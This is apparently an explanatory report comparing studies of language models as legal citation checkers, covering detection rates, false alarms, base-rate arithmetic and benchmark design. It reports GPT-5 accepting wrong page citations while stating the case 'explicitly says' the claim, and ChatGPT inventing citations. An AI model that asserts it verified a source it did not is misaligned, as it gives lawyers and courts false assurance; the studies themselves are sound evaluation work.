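The last row covers wrong page numbers, which are the least serious of the three errors. The cited case still supports the claim, and a lawyer only has to correct a number. Models caught most citations to a different case from the same opinion, an error much closer to what ChatGPT did with *Rimstat*. The last row therefore doesn't mean that models miss half of all misrepresentations.

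The figures for briefs are also uncertain. The collection contained only 145 citations with page numbers even before Verma removed those that gave no direct support, so differences of several points between models could be due to chance.

The wrong pages show how the models reach their verdicts. In one altered citation, a passage quotes a casino company's securities case for the idea that courts must read statements in context, but the page supplied to GPT-5 describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said that the case "explicitly says" what the passage cites it for. GPT-5 gave this kind of explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed.

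Some of the rationales that Verma calls invented may have been recalled from training. In another example, GPT-5 said that page 2355 of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* stated the rule that age must be the deciding cause of a dismissal. That rule is actually on page 2352. *Gross* probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model may have answered from that instead of from the page. Either way, the explanation gives a lawyer false assurance that somebody has checked the page.

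A simple text search could catch many of these errors without a language model. Most of the altered passages contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the supplied page. A search would find nearly all of those, though it would have to allow for brackets, ellipses and scanning errors. In the other 8%, the page contained the quoted words, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept the citation.

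### More errors caught, more false alarms

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt telling the models to look for quoted words on the page, reject a page that was merely on the right topic, and not say that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table shows the results for court opinions, in percent.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
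|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o caught more wrong pages than any other model, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest. But much of GPT-4o's recall comes from flagging many citations, since flagging citations at random at its false-positive rate would catch 35% of the errors. GPT-4o was 1.7 times as likely to flag a wrong page as to flag a valid citation, while Opus was about nine times as likely.

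Which of the two is more useful depends on who reads the warnings. A lawyer with a short brief and a week to spare might accept GPT-4o's false alarms to catch more errors, but a court clerk screening hundreds of filings could not accept them.

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate rose from 11.9% to 36.4%, but not Opus, which caught 15 more of every 100 wrong pages and flagged only one more of every 100 valid citations. On briefs, the share of wrong pages Opus caught rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, and its false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.1%.

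### How many warnings are right?

Because most citations are valid, even a checker with a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 citations, 50 of them bad. GPT-5, with a recall of 55.5% and a false-positive rate of 11.6%, would flag about 28 of the bad citations and about 110 of the 950 valid ones. Only about one in five of its 138 warnings would be correct.

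| Checker | Warnings | Correct | False alarms | Share correct | Bad citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 28 | 110 | 20% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 362 | 30 | 332 | 8% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 18 | 39 | 32% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 74 | 26 | 48 | 35% | 24 |

If $b$ is the share of citations that are bad (the base rate), $r$ the checker's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

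$$\text{share of warnings that are correct} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With GPT-5's error rates, 61% of the checker's warnings are correct when a quarter of the citations are bad, 20% when 5% are bad, and about 5% when 1% are bad. The same checker's warnings therefore become less reliable as writing models produce fewer bad citations.

The example assumes that every bad citation gives the wrong page, which is the hardest kind of error to catch. If all 50 cited unrelated cases instead, GPT-5 would catch nearly all of them, but it would still raise 110 false alarms, and only 31% of its warnings would be correct. When bad citations are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than raising recall.

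GPT-5 would still save work in this example. A reviewer could read the 138 flagged citations instead of all 1,000 and find 28 of the 50 errors. But the 862 unflagged citations would still contain 22 bad ones, or 2.6%, compared with 5% of the full set. The absence of a flag roughly halves the risk that a citation is bad, which is not enough to justify filing without reading the cases.

False alarms inflate an estimated error rate much as gaps in a database do. In the example, GPT-5 flags 13.8% of the citations when only 5% are bad. The correction is

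$$b = \frac{F - f}{r - f}$$

where $F$ is the share flagged. Like the correction for coverage, it needs very accurate inputs. With the same 13.8% flagged, a false-positive rate of 10% would imply that 8.3% of the citations are bad, and a rate of 13% would imply 1.9%. An evaluator would have to measure the rate on the same kind of document. Verma's rates come from court opinions and briefs that people wrote, and they could be different for text from a model.

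### Finding errors without being given the case

Verma gave models the citation to check and the relevant text. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues gave models neither. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short texts, and the model has to find any errors in each. A thousand are excerpts from the team's collection of pre-ChatGPT appeal briefs, and the team put errors into half of them. The other 300 are one-sentence summaries of real cases, written by language models for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues.

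The table shows the five types of error and how many of each the full benchmark contains. The last two columns give the share of errors that two models caught on the 390 test items when they could search CourtListener and the web.

| Error | How it arose | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Invented volume, reporter and page | 158 | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | Name or numbers taken from another real case | 189 | 100% | 100% |
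| Wrong pinpoint | An earlier page of the same decision | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresentation | An altered claim, or a model's false summary | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |

Wrong pinpoints are again the hardest, here partly because of missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because official page numbers often exist only in commercial databases.

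The next table compares the models with and without search. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that it flags. All figures are percentages.

| System | Precision without search | Recall without search | F1 without search | Precision with search | Recall with search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 |
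| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.9 | 31.5 | 37.4 | 28.9 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

The study gives its best F1 as 55.0% in the abstract and 68.8% in the conclusion. Both are correct. GPT-5 scored 55.0% in the team's search system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, scored 68.8% with Opus 4.8. GPT-5 caught more of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with one in four for Claude Code. Claude Code caught very few wrong pinpoint citations. The published figure is 3.6%. Its margin of 14 points is implausible, but Claude Code's overall recall is consistent with a figure that low.

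Search raised every model's recall but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1, partly because the test set contains 132 valid citations that CourtListener's lookup can't find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The stronger systems more often looked elsewhere or didn't decide whether the citation was valid.

Being thorough took GPT-5 many steps. It averaged 15 per item, although the median item has only two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of items. The longest brief the team collected has over 1,000 citations.

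GPT-5's precision may be somewhat higher than it looks. The team assumed that the original briefs were error-free, but the agent's flags led them to 17 small mistakes, such as 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460. They rechecked only the flags for nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotations, so some of the "false" flags on page numbers and claims may also be right.

Errors are unusually common in this benchmark, with 1,107 among 4,499 citations, or about one in four. In documents with fewer errors, a smaller share of each system's flags would be correct.

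### Checking a claim against the whole decision

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) report much higher scores. They tested models on explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what the case held. They had a language model write 849 accurate notes about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and then distort them, for a total of 3,396 claims. Some distorted claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Others add something the decision doesn't contain, such as a precedent the court never cited.

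Seven models then read each claim with the full decision and labeled it supported, refuted or not found. Their accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those with no basis in it. They rejected 2.2% of the accurate claims.

Demir and Canbaz define the false entailment rate as the share of bad claims that a model accepts. It equals 100% minus the checker's recall on bad claims, so it is not the checker's false-positive rate. A model can label most claims correctly and still have a high false entailment rate. Llama 3.3 got 81% of the labels right but accepted 49% of the claims with no basis in the decision. It did worst on invented precedents, recognizing only 24% of those claims as unsupported, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash.

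These results probably overstate how well the models would check real citations. Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score but also seems to have written the claims, which could have given it an advantage. Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels. A note that summarizes a decision is also easier to check than a legal argument that relies on one. Still, most of the models did well when given the whole decision to read, which is how a careful lawyer would check a citation.

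### Do people agree on what counts as support?

Most of the models in Demir and Canbaz's test accepted a claim that describes a decision as an appeal "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section makes it a crime to leave the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, so the description is accurate. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as not found because the words don't appear in the decision, and they treat the models' answer as a failure to stick to the text.

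Many lawyers would accept the models' description, because a reader who looked up the statute would find that the description was not misleading. The strict rule is a reasonable test of whether a model relies only on the supplied document, but it is a poor definition of misrepresentation.

Human agreement is fairly high where researchers have measured it, though the samples are small.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
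|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | 250 search-engine responses, three annotators each | At least 82% between pairs |
| Verma | 10 citations from opinions, three legal analysts | All three agreed on 9 |
| Verma | 10 citations from briefs, three legal analysts | All three agreed on 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 altered claims, checked by a second expert | 95% |

Verma's analysts also agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one of them agreed only 70% of the time for briefs. They judged just 23 citations from each source. They had the whole cited decision, whereas the models saw only one page, so their tasks were not quite the same. The appendix describes seven of the ten shared brief citations as swaps within the same document, although Verma says such swaps were impossible to create for briefs.

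If 12% of the altered citations still support their claims, a perfect checker would reach only 88% recall. This could explain some of the models' misses, but not recall as low as 37% to 61% on wrong pages.

Lawyers argue by analogy, so two careful readers can disagree about how far an old ruling extends to new facts without either being wrong. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou and colleagues give the example of *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision in which the justices wrote several conflicting opinions about abortion and precedent. A yes-or-no label suits *Rimstat*, but not a precedent whose meaning the parties are litigating. A third label for arguable support would keep those cases from counting as errors or successes.

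### Do injected errors resemble real ones?

By injecting errors, an evaluator gets known right answers with little effort, but some injected errors are easier to catch than real ones. Liu and colleagues built their nonexistent citations from reporters that don't exist, while ChatGPT's *Varghese* citation used a real reporter, which makes a failed lookup harder to interpret. GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent citations is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle *Varghese*.

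Other injected errors are subtler than the real ones. The benchmark's misquotations change "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions," which keeps the meaning. In a real filing from 2025, a plaintiff attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* an entire sentence about courts' power to punish bad faith that isn't in the decision. A text search would catch both errors, but only the invented sentence could mislead a judge about what the Supreme Court said.

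Some of the wrong page numbers may point to pages that do support the claim. Liu and colleagues always chose a page between the start of the decision and the correct page, and judges often summarize their conclusions early in an opinion.

The benchmark's misrepresentations include natural errors. When the team checked the 300 summaries from the earlier study against Westlaw, they found only 42 correct. The other 258 make up most of the benchmark's 416 misrepresentations. But the models in that study had to state a case's main holding from little more than its citation, rather than choose a case to support an argument. A real brief in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains no such rule. The closest test of this kind of error is probably Verma's swap of one case for another from the same opinion,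 which models caught 74% to 93% of the time.

Verma also tried a more realistic kind of swap, replacing a case with one that it criticizes or distinguishes (explains why it doesn't apply). With the ordinary prompt, the models caught 68% to 100% of these swaps, although Verma suggests they may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. The bigger problem was false alarms on valid citations to such cases, which reached about 75% for GPT-4o. Neither result is precise, because each group had only 17 to 37 examples.

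Liu and colleagues recommend adding naturally occurring errors to their benchmark, and court rulings on AI-written filings are an obvious source. To find errors that nobody in court noticed, legal experts would have to read the cited cases for a random sample of model-written citations, including those that no checker flagged.
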